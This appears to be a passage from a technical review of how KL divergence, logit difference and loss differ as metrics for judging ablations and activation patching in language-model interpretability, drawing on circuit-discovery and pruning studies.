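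A small KL divergence puts no comparable limit on the change in logit difference. If the wrong answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the logit difference falls by about 4.6, while the KL divergence is about 0.0001 nats. A lower starting probability could make the fall arbitrarily large while barely changing the KL divergence.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that KL divergence limits how far apart two models' logits can be if both models give every token at least some minimum probability τ. The paper measures the distance between all the logits after subtracting each model's average logit. The limit contains a factor of 4(ln τ)²/τ, so it is only informative when the KL divergence is about as small as τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002, and in real models it is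 far lower. Conversely, close logits guarantee close predictions, because the squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them and still have very different internal representations. The representations can differ in directions that mainly affect tokens with almost no probability. Nielsen and colleagues also trained student models on synthetic data and images, and found that students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of the teacher's internal structure than students trained with KL divergence. These experiments compare separately trained models, not a model with and without one component. But the proof means that a small KL divergence is not enough, in general, to show that a component does nothing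 inside the model.

### Long outputs

All of these limits apply to one token. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete replies is, by the chain rule, the sum of the expected divergences at each position. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. At 10 nats, the limit from Pinsker's inequality is more than 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. Even under the data-processing bound, a final answer that the intact model reached 90% of the time could fall to one in 100,000.

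An ablation may do far less damage than that, since the 10 nats might come entirely from small changes in wording. But to guarantee that no property of the complete reply changes by more than 7 points, the average would have to be at most 0.00001 nats per token. The chain rule also requires an average over text that the intact model generates. A sum over a fixed document usefully describes that document, but it gives no such guarantee about what either model would write.

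Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same problem, because the model that writes the training examples often differs slightly from the one they are updating. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated how far this could distort the estimated improvement in reward. For replies of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token, the classical limit on the error is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their best limit for a similar case, which also assumes a total of 0.01 nats over the whole reply, is 4.1, which is much lower but still exceeds the maximum reward.

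They also prove that a small expected total does not limit the largest divergence at a single token. In their example, the divergence is 1 nat in a context that occurs with probability p and zero everywhere else. As p shrinks, so does the expected total, but the models disagree just as strongly whenever that context occurs. Similarly, if a component acts in only one context in a thousand, its average KL divergence could be 0.001 nats even if removing it completely changed the prediction in those contexts.

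The position of a change also matters. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an early change affects everything the model writes afterwards, so using the same limit at every token suits long replies poorly. Its training method sets limits that depend on position and keeps a running budget for the divergence so far. In an ablation, a small increase in the probability of opening with "Sorry" may therefore matter more than a larger change in the last sentence.

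### Two arguments for KL divergence as a measure of importance

Two papers from 2026 use these inequalities to relate KL divergence to whether a model's answer changes. Both study removing parts of the input rather than parts of the model, but the mathematics is the same.

GRPO, the usual training method, gives every token in a solution the same credit. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead gave more credit to tokens with a larger effect on the model's final answer. They measured this effect by masking one token at a time and calculating the KL divergence at the position where the answer appears. They justify this with Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the divergence is close to zero, masking the token cannot substantially change the probability of any set of answers, including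 the set an automatic checker would accept as correct.

One test of the scores used 500 solutions, replacing tokens with the model's second choice and letting the model finish the solution again. Some replacements changed whether the answer was correct, and the KL scores found more of these tokens than a score based on the model's uncertainty did. Training with the KL scores also raised Qwen2.5-7B's average result on mathematics benchmarks from 51.3 to 53.7, while random credit gave 51.1. These results are good evidence that KL divergence measured at the answer is useful for ranking tokens. Neither experiment tested whether tokens with very low scores are safe to ignore.

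In the low-mass example, Pinsker's inequality holds but does not rule out a loss that matters. It allows a change of up to 7 percentage points, and the right answer's probability falls by only 0.9 points, from 1.9% to 1.0%. That loss is small for a model that answers once. But Li, Kang and colleagues also report how often a model succeeds at least once in 32 attempts. If the answer is a single token and the attempts are independent, that success rate would fall from 46% to 28%.

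The argument therefore holds only if the correct answers already have substantial probability at the measured position, or if only absolute changes matter. Early in training, the model may not mark its final answer in the required format, so the researchers start with the distribution at the last position instead. Their preferred score later averages the logits over all positions in the answer. This average does not give a distribution over complete answers, so Pinsker's inequality does not directly apply to the checker's verdict on a multi-token answer. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the distribution may be only weakly related to what the checker accepts.

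Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, reason from a visible change in the answer to the KL divergence. Their system answers questions from retrieved documents, then removes one document at a time to see whether the answer changes. Their software did not provide token probabilities, so they needed a reason to treat a change in the text as a sign of a change in the distribution.

When a model gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below ½, a small enough KL divergence rules out a change of top token. If removing a document makes a different token come first, the old top token can have at most half of the probability. It has therefore lost at least ½ − ε, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least 2(½ − ε)². For a model that gives its top token a probability of 90%, this bound is 0.32 nats, so any smaller KL divergence guarantees that the next token under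 greedy decoding stays the same.

An unchanged answer does not imply a small KL divergence. In an example from Faizan and Alharthi, the top token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while that of the only other token rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The model still gives the same answer, but the KL divergence is 0.226 nats (the paper prints 0.092, which does not match its own formula). An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that a document had no influence.

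This guarantee is strong only when the model is confident in its first choice. Otherwise, a change of first choice still implies some KL divergence, since identical distributions have the same top token, but the amount may be negligible. The minimum falls from 0.32 nats at 90% confidence to 0.02 at 60%, and the proposition does not apply to the near-tie between 0.40 and 0.39. Faizan and Alharthi did not check the bound against measured divergences, and they switched off document removal for their main run of 7,405 questions, so only their proof supports it.

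A model can also assign high probability to a token unrelated to the task. Suppose it assigns 95% to "The" as the first word of its reply and 2% to the two answer tokens combined. By the proposition, a KL divergence of 0.0099 nats guarantees that the model will still begin with "The". But the ablation could have erased its entire preference between the two answers at that position.

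## Experiments that score the same intervention with several metrics

In principle, an ablation can destroy a model's preference between two unlikely answers while the KL divergence stays close to zero. The most direct evidence of this in practice would be an ablation of one component that collapses the logit difference but produces a KL divergence near zero, on prompts where the intact model gives both answers little probability. None of the studies reviewed here reports such a result. Several do score the same intervention with more than one metric, and the choice of metric often changes which components look important.

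### Which attention heads each metric detects

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared metrics for activation patching. They ran a model on a normal prompt and saved its internal values, then ran it on an altered prompt that changed the key information. Finally, they ran the altered prompt again with one component's output overwritten by its saved value, and measured how far that change alone restored the original answer. Ablation works in the opposite direction, by removing a component to test whether the model still works without it.

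One activation patching study scored each patched run by the rise in the right answer's probability, the rise in logit difference, and the fall in KL divergence from the normal run. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately and averaged the scores over 500 prompts. A head counted as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. A detected head could be helpful, if restoring it moved the model back toward the right name, or harmful, if restoring it moved the model further away.

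The results depended on both the metric and the names they changed. In one version they swapped the repeated name, so that "John gave a drink to" became "Mary gave a drink to". In another they replaced the two opening names with unrelated ones and kept the later "John". The table shows how many of the known name movers and negative name movers they detected.

| Change to the prompt | Metric | Name movers (of 3) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
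|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name swapped | Probability | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated name swapped | Logit difference | 1 | 2 |
| Repeated name swapped | KL divergence | 1 | 2 |
| Opening names replaced | Probability | 1 | 0 |
| Opening names replaced | Logit difference | 3 | 2 |
| Opening names replaced | KL divergence | 3 | 0 |

Probability did worst because it cannot fall below zero. With the repeated name swapped, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero) lowered it by 0.022, most of the possible fall, but this was below the 0.027 cut-off for detection.

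Zhang and Nanda then made the problem more extreme by replacing all three names with unrelated ones. The original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative name mover, while logit difference still detected them. They did not report KL divergence for this test. The low probability came from altering the prompt. The intact model gave the right name a probability of 0.481 on the normal prompts, so the task itself does not have low answer mass.

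The intact model gave the right name a probability of 0.481, which helps explain why KL divergence did fairly well on IOI. KL divergence weights the name's term by that probability, however unlikely the name becomes on the altered prompt. If restoring a harmful head cut the name's probability from 0.0005 to 0.0001, the probability score would change by only 0.0004, but the name's term in the KL divergence would grow by 0.481 × ln 5, or 0.77 nats. If the intact model had given the name a probability of only 0.01, the same drop would add 0.016 nats.

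With the opening names replaced, however, KL divergence missed both negative name movers, and it missed them again when Zhang and Nanda added noise to the names instead. Logit difference detected both of these harmful heads on the same prompts and patches. This is the closest published evidence here to a case where KL divergence is small but the component matters. Low answer mass is an unlikely cause, because the model still gave the right name a probability of about one half. The paper explains why probability failed as a metric, but not why KL divergence missed these heads. A head could also be missed without having a small effect, because the cut-off depends on how widely the scores of all 144 heads vary.

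### Other tasks and other disagreements

Zhang and Nanda found similar disagreements in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation by naming the next argument of a function. They patched each head at each position in 200 prompts. When they replaced the argument's name in the function definition, logit difference detected first-layer heads 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5 at that position, but KL divergence and probability detected none of them.

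At least one of these misses matters, because head 0.5 belongs to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues recovered it when they ran their ACDC algorithm with KL divergence, so the metric can detect this head. The miss may come from the direction of the test or from the cut-off.

KL divergence can also detect an effect that other metrics miss. On the task of completing a range of years, with the starting year replaced, it was the only one of the three metrics to identify head 10.7 as harmful. However, it did not identify head 10.4 as helpful, while logit difference did. Logit difference was the sum of the logits for all valid years minus the sum for all invalid ones, so it gave a year the model would almost never choose as much weight as a likely one.

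None of these experiments tests a case where the relevant tokens hold little of the probability. On a sample of the year prompts, Conmy and colleagues measured a gap of 84 percentage points between the probability of valid and invalid years, so the valid years held at least 84% of the probability. Researchers tend to study tasks that a model already does well and confidently, where a small KL divergence is least likely to hide a drop in performance.

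The choice of metric can also change which part of a prompt looks important. For factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, five at a time, and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the same patches gave the last token 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens by probability, but only 0.77 times by logit difference. When they replaced the subject instead, the last token had the larger effect on both metrics, 4.33 times by probability and 1.22 times by logit difference.

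On arithmetic problems, they also tried a metric from earlier work that divides changes in probability by the probability itself. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, this metric peaked extremely sharply at certain layers. They traced the peak to the denominator. The original answer's probability was usually tiny on the altered prompts, so dividing by it magnified every difference between layers.

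### Noise compared with replaced tokens

Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of altering the prompt while using the same metric. One adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token representations. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but when they replaced tokens instead, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. This held for both probability and logit difference, so a better metric would not have settled the disagreement. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacing tokens gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

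Their explanation is that noise can put the model into a state it would never reach on real text. On IOI, attention head 0.10 normally helps by detecting that a name has appeared before. When they added noise to the repeated name, this head appeared harmful under both probability and KL divergence. Noise also disturbed the name mover heads. These heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name in normal prompts, but with noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

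In a further test, they restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When they had replaced a token, this recovered 1.04 of the logit difference, where 1 means full recovery. When they had added noise instead, it recovered only 0.49. They call the evidence tentative, but recommend replacing tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists. Any metric computed after an ablation has the same problem if the ablation puts the model into an unnatural state.

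### What changed when ACDC used a task metric

When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with logit difference instead of KL divergence, it removed components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Removing many such components can produce a circuit that does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. On IOI, some circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the intact model.

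To compare the two choices, they ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured how well it separated the connections in previously published circuits from all other connections. The score is the area under a curve of true positives against false positives, where 1 means perfect separation.

| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task metric |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Range of years | 0.853 | 0.461 |
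| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 |

KL divergence did much better than the task metric on two tasks and about equally well on the third. According to the paper's text, the task metric worked better for Python documentation, but the paper's table does not support this. The advantage of KL divergence also depends on the search method. For a method that ranks components by their gradients, the score on IOI rose from 0.789 to 0.836 when Conmy and colleagues switched from KL divergence to logit difference.

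They acknowledge that agreement with published circuits is an imperfect test, because the people who found those circuits by hand probably included some unnecessary connections and missed some necessary ones.

With logit difference, ACDC never recovered the negative name movers, the harmful heads in the IOI circuit. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at a very low threshold of about 0.004 nats, roughly one-fourteenth of the 0.0575 used for the paper's main IOI circuit. At that threshold, it kept 443 connections, including some from heads outside the published circuit.

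Conmy and colleagues tested a rule that removes a connection only if the logit difference barely changes in either direction. This would protect harmful heads, but on IOI the rule recovered the circuit less well than both KL divergence and the ordinary logit-difference rule.

### Paired scores for whole circuits

The closest substitute for the missing pair of measurements is in the same paper, but it covers whole circuits instead of single components. On the Python documentation task, Conmy and colleagues kept only the connections in a proposed circuit, overwrote the rest with values from altered prompts, and measured both KL divergence and mean logit difference.

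| What they kept | Connections | KL divergence (nats) | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC circuit, low KL threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC circuit, chosen by logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Eight hand-picked heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC circuit, higher KL threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

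Among the five circuits, those with higher KL divergence always have lower logit difference. KL divergence is still a useful check on logit difference. It shows that the 258-connection circuit's predictions differ noticeably from the full model's, even though the circuit's higher logit difference would suggest success on its own.

The last two rows also show a risk in scoring a circuit by its overlap with a published one. The 34-connection circuit closely matches the one researchers found by hand, but both circuits give the wrong names higher scores than the right name on average.

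The same KL divergence can correspond to different losses of performance on different tasks. On IOI, the published circuit had a KL divergence of 0.44 nats and kept 79% of the intact model's logit difference. On the range-of-years task, the published circuit had a KL divergence of 0.078 nats and kept 86% of the intact model's difference in probability between valid and invalid years. The KL divergence was more than five times as high on IOI, but the proportional loss, measured with a different metric on each task, was only about one and a half times as large.

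### Strengths and flaws of each metric

The table below gives Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 assessment of these metrics' strengths and flaws, with IOI as the example.

| Metric | Continuous | Rises linearly with the model's confidence | Separates "Mary or John?" from "is the next word a name?" | Can improve when a patch breaks the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
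| Logit of the right answer | Yes | Usually | Yes | Maybe |
| Log-probability | Yes | Not near a probability of 1 | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy or rank | No | No | No | No |

They prefer logit difference because the logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probabilities. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point in one context and by 40 in another.

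Accuracy has a similar but more severe problem. If many components each contribute a little, removing any one of them may leave the top answer unchanged, so all of them look unimportant. Alternatively, the component that happens to push the right answer into first place can look solely responsible for it.

The main flaw of logit difference, shown in the last column, is that a patch can raise it simply by damaging the model. On an altered prompt, the model often gives the wrong answer a high probability, and damaging the model lowers that probability. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.03, a logit difference of −3. If a patch damages the model so badly that every token becomes equally likely, the logit difference rises to zero. If the value on the unaltered prompt is +3, the patch appears to have restored half of the behaviour.

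Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the log-probability of each answer separately. That check would reveal this case, and so would KL divergence, because the right answer's probability has also collapsed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a probability of 0.60 for the right answer on the normal prompt, that answer's term in the KL divergence would rise from 1.8 to 6.2 nats.

In an ablation, the same kind of damage has the opposite effect on logit difference. The intact model usually favours the right answer, so breaking the model lowers the logit difference. A component that every task needs can therefore look specific to the task being tested.

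KL divergence is not in their table. By the same criteria, it is continuous but not linear in the logits, and it does not separate the two questions about names.

### What later studies kept

Later researchers continued to use both kinds of metric, often with changes to deal with irrelevant tokens or numerical problems. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changed the knowledge stored in Llama models. They used KL divergence to compare the predicted probabilities for the first token of each answer before and after fine-tuning. They left most of the vocabulary out of the calculation because the original model often gave a high probability to filler words such as "the" and "a", which they worried would distort the result.

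They therefore took the fine-tuned model's ten most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 in each model, and calculated the KL divergence between the two rescaled distributions. This is close to measuring only the choice among the answer tokens, without multiplying by the answer mass. If the ten tokens held only 40% of the probability before fine-tuning and nearly all of it afterward, that shift alone would add about 0.92 nats to the ordinary KL divergence and nothing to the rescaled one.

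With the rescaled measure, the difference from the original model first fell and then rose as the number of training examples increased. Models that differed more from the original answered fewer questions correctly. The test covered facts that the original model already knew well.

Rescaling still counts filler words that stay in the top ten, and it ignores a right answer that falls out of the top ten. Ye and colleagues also do not show the ordinary KL divergence for comparison in the main text, so their concern about filler words is reasonable, but they do not measure how much difference those words made.

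Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used logit difference for IOI and a difference in probabilities for tasks with many right answers, such as the range of years. They report that KL divergence did not qualitatively change their conclusions, but they do not show those results. This is some evidence that the choice of metric matters less for broad conclusions about how circuits vary on such tasks than for finding particular heads.

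The main results leave out KL divergence because it sometimes came out as infinite, for example on the small model Pythia-160M. Softmax in theory gives every token a probability above zero, but a computer rounds a sufficiently small number down to exactly zero, and the KL formula then divides by it. The true contribution of such a token can be negligible. If its probability falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to e⁻¹⁰⁴, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic, its term is only about 0.000000008 nats. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids the problem.

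Wu and colleagues also show how much a conclusion can depend on whether a researcher divides by the size of the original effect. Their usual score compares the effect of altering a prompt on a circuit's output with the effect on the full model's output. On one sentence, the circuit's error was 20 times the size of the effect on the full model, while most similar sentences had low errors.

Such extreme scores usually came from sentences on which the full model's effect was close to zero, so even a small error became a large ratio. When they measured the error without dividing by the full model's effect, the largest errors tended to come from sentences with strong effects instead. They conclude that an extreme ratio on one sentence does not show that the circuit has failed badly.

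In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used a measure related to KL divergence to study personalisation. They gave five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters pairs of conversations that were identical except that one contained subtle hints about the user's race, gender or age, and then asked for film recommendations. To find the layers responsible for personalisation, they copied the internal state at the last token from the conversation with hints into the neutral one, one layer at a time. They then measured how close this brought the next-token distribution to the one the model produced with hints.

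They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. It cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. They wanted this limit because the first token of a film title may be likely in one conversation and almost impossible in the other, which can make the ordinary KL divergence very large.

In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for more than 90% of the divergence. These were mostly the first pieces of film titles associated with the user's supposed identity. Filler words were not a problem here, probably because the researchers had asked for only titles and years, so the relevant tokens had substantial probability. The result does not extend to low-divergence cases. When ranking layers, the researchers also excluded the 40% of samples where the hints had changed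 the output least.

Seven to nine of the top ten layers stayed the same when a symmetric KL divergence or total variation distance replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In models with 32 to 40 layers, about three would overlap by chance. But all three measures compare the whole distribution, so their agreement does not show that a task-specific metric would pick the same layers.

In the same study, Yan and colleagues also scored an ablation in two ways. They removed an internal direction associated with one kind of hint and measured how far the descriptions of the recommended films moved from those the model gave in response to that hint alone. The second score was the number of films that a language model had labelled as stereotypical for the group.

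In Mistral-7B, with hints about both race and gender, removing the race direction moved the descriptions by 0.226 on a distance scale based on cosine similarity, but the share of race-labelled films did not fall at any strength tested. With hints about gender and age, removing the age direction at the greatest strength changed the distance by only −0.008, while the share of age-labelled films fell by up to 2.4 percentage points, possibly at a different strength. Neither score is a KL divergence, but a researcher who measured only the distance would have concluded that removing the age direction had no effect.

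## What measurements on ordinary text show

Researchers often test ablations on ordinary text, such as web pages, instead of prompts written for one task. They then average the KL divergence over thousands or millions of tokens. This average can be tiny even if disabling the component completely changes the prediction on the few tokens where it acts.

### Dilution by averaging

Suppose that disabling a component produces a KL divergence of 5 nats on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest. The average is only 0.005 nats, but on the affected token an answer's probability can fall from 90% to 0.3%. Disabling a different component might produce 0.005 nats on every token, which gives the same average, but then no answer's probability can change by more than 5 percentage points.

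*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* reports a KL divergence of 0.005 nats for its most influential attention head. That value is consistent with a head that does very little everywhere, but also with a head that is essential to one rare kind of sentence.

Low answer mass differs from dilution by averaging because it makes the KL divergence small even at the position where the model loses the task. With dilution, the KL divergence at that position is large, and a researcher who saves the value for each token can find it. The two problems can occur together. If a model lost a 95-to-5 preference with a KL divergence of only 0.0099 nats, and this happened on one token in a thousand, the average would be about 0.00001 nats.

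The divergence between two models can be concentrated at a small fraction of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. It cannot exceed 0.69 nats at any position, so the remaining positions could add at most 0.014 nats to the average. The team then had the trained model write solutions to competition problems, but used the original model's next token wherever the two diverged strongly. This changed about 29 tokens per solution and reduced accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly the original model's level.

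A large KL divergence does not always identify the tokens that matter. *Less is More* (2026) reports that, when a small model learns from a larger one, the 100 tokens with the highest divergence account for about 93% of a reply's total divergence, but training the small model on only those tokens barely worked.

### One attention head on web text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small using both KL divergence and change in loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower loss means better prediction.

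"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" reports that head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, has a useful role on OpenWebText, a reproduction of GPT-2's training data. When earlier layers predict that a word will appear again, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

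The plotted average effects of this head are about 0.01 nats for both KL divergence and loss. But the 5% of tokens on which the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In a sample of those tokens, 80% were cases of copy suppression.

KL divergence and loss give different weights to the same changes in probability. Let r(t) be how often token t really comes next in a given context. Disabling a component then changes the average loss by

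Σ r(t) × ln[ p(t) / q(t) ].

This is the KL formula with r in place of the first p. If the intact model's predictions matched real text exactly, the change in loss and the KL divergence would be equal. Otherwise, the loss can fall while the KL divergence is positive. A fall in loss means that the component was making predictions worse.

In the earlier example, an ablation changed the probabilities of "Mary", "the" and "John" from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The KL divergence is 0.085 nats regardless of which words people actually write, but the change in average loss depends on how often they write each one. If they used the three words equally often, the ablation would lower the average loss by 0.25 nats.

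A component's helpful and harmful effects can also cancel in the average change in loss, but not in the average KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, 8.10 and 9.5, were harmful on most tokens but helped on average. Someone who looked only at the average change in loss could therefore miss a component that changes many predictions, and KL divergence would be the better measure.

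*Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head* tested how much of head 10.7's effect copy suppression explains by disabling everything else the head does. It compared the resulting KL divergence with the divergence from disabling the head's whole direct effect on the output. By this measure, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect on average. The paper then sorted the predictions into 100 groups by how much disabling the head changed them. In the group with the largest changes, copy suppression explained 88.1%. The overall average does not show that the explanation fits best where the head has the most influence.

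The result also depends on the metric. Copy suppression explained 82% of the net change in loss, but only 45% of the absolute change, in which gains and losses don't cancel. One reason is that an ablation can greatly change the probability of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct. If that probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the loss at that position rises by 2.3 nats, while the KL divergence can be as low as 0.0014 nats. This is the low-mass problem on ordinary text, where writers often choose a word to which the model gave a low probability. The researchers did find more tokens with a KL divergence near zero and a larger change in loss than the reverse.

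In another test, the researchers disabled only head 10.7's influence on later components. The loss rose about twice as much as when they left its influence on head 11.10 in place, but the KL divergence was nearly the same. Head 11.10 also suppresses copying, and it does so too strongly when it receives no signal that head 10.7 has already suppressed it. These results are averages over whole texts, not measurements on a task with known answer tokens, but they show that similar KL divergences can accompany quite different increases in loss.

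### Effective weights and helpful weights

A component with a low average KL divergence may be useless, or it may be useful only on rare occasions. The Transformer Circuits Thread study of interference weights offers some of the most detailed evidence on this question because it measures how individual connections affect both the output and the loss.

Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million "virtual weights". Each virtual weight directly connects two interpretable parts, such as an input token and the logit of an output token. In the original model, all these connections have to pass through a much smaller internal vector, so some of them may be interference, meaning side effects that are useless or even harmful.

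A virtual weight's **effectiveness** is an estimate of the KL divergence from removing it, computed with the variance approximation and averaged over about 537 million tokens. Its **helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. A weight needs some effectiveness to be helpful, but effectiveness doesn't measure whether the weight's effect is good or bad.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which "E" follows the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Removing this weight would improve the predictions slightly. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from the same token, because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it. Ranking by effectiveness drops "utions" and moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which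 is even more common after "IN". In this case, a small KL divergence correctly indicates that the connection is unimportant.

The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model has a loss of 3.38. Removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of this improvement, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. Ranking weights by effectiveness also worked far better than removing the numerically smallest ones. This is good evidence that KL divergence can guide pruning when the goal is to preserve average prediction.

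### Noise or rare skill?

The pruning results do not show that the removed weights were all noise. An average rise of 0.011 nats per token could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from a rise of 11 nats on one token in a thousand and no change on the rest.

Effectiveness can also understate how useful a weight is, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the target token. Suppose a weight multiplies the odds of a token by e, bringing its probability up to 0.1%. Removing the weight gives a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats. If the token really comes next 5% of the time in that context, removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.05 nats, more than 100 times as much. If the token never comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.0006 nats, yet effectiveness is the same in both cases. Training tends to correct a mismatch as large as 5%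 against 0.1%, so such cases should be uncommon, except perhaps in contexts that were rare in training.

The researchers estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. The middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful weights, so effectiveness could not separate them. All the weights at the top were helpful, and the most effective one in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight.

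In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% had positive average helpfulness, and 13% never affected the loss. The researchers estimated that a model could keep 90% of the total positive helpfulness with only 2.4% of its virtual weights, but would need 13.6% to keep 99%. These estimates add up the effects of single weights and ignore interactions between them. They suggest that most weights with low effectiveness contribute very little, but that many still contribute something.

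With enough data, helpfulness can show whether a weight improves prediction on average over the training text. Because it is also an average, it cannot by itself distinguish a weak general contribution from a strong specialised one. A weight that lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in ten million has the same helpfulness as one that lowers it by 0.0000001 nats on every token. In measurements on batches of 16,384 tokens, a typical weight lowered the loss on some batches and raised it on others, even if its average helpfulness was clearly positive. To find a rare skill, a researcher would have to look at the contexts where the weight helps.

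*Distributed Specialization* (2025) measures loss on rare tokens only, to find neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models that have an unusually large effect on those tokens when disabled. It leaves out the very rarest tokens because they behave inconsistently. But a rare skill can use common tokens. Arithmetic, for example, uses digits, which are common in ordinary text.

### Five heads that matter for mathematics

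Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found a specialised skill that a general test would miss. They searched the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B for those it needs for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They disabled random groups of heads, recorded the model's accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution.

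Setting the outputs of the top five heads to zero reduced GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 percentage points on average, while general performance fell by only 1.0 point. On a separate arithmetic test, accuracy fell by 60.2 points. In one set of results, disabling just one head cut GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 50.4% and left the general score unchanged.

As a control, they disabled five random heads instead. GSM8K accuracy fell by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so losing any five heads would not explain the large drop seen with the mathematics heads. On the same four general benchmarks, the random heads caused an average drop of about 1.1 points, almost the same as the mathematics heads did, so general performance alone does not distinguish the five heads that the model most needs for GSM8K from five chosen at random.

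General performance here means average accuracy, not KL divergence, on four benchmarks that mostly test language understanding, common sense and knowledge: HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU. Accuracy can stay the same while the probabilities change, so disabling these heads might produce a noticeable KL divergence even on the general questions. GSM8K answers also take many steps, and small changes at several steps could add up to a wrong answer without a large divergence at any one token.

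The experiment therefore shows that a general measure can miss the loss of a specialised skill, but it does not show how large the average KL divergence would be on web text. Averaging would probably dilute the effect, because earlier researchers found that two of these heads, 16.21 and 15.13, attend to the two numbers in an arithmetic expression, and such expressions make up only a small part of ordinary text. A direct test would measure the KL divergence caused by the same ablation on both web text and GSM8K, and save the value for each token.

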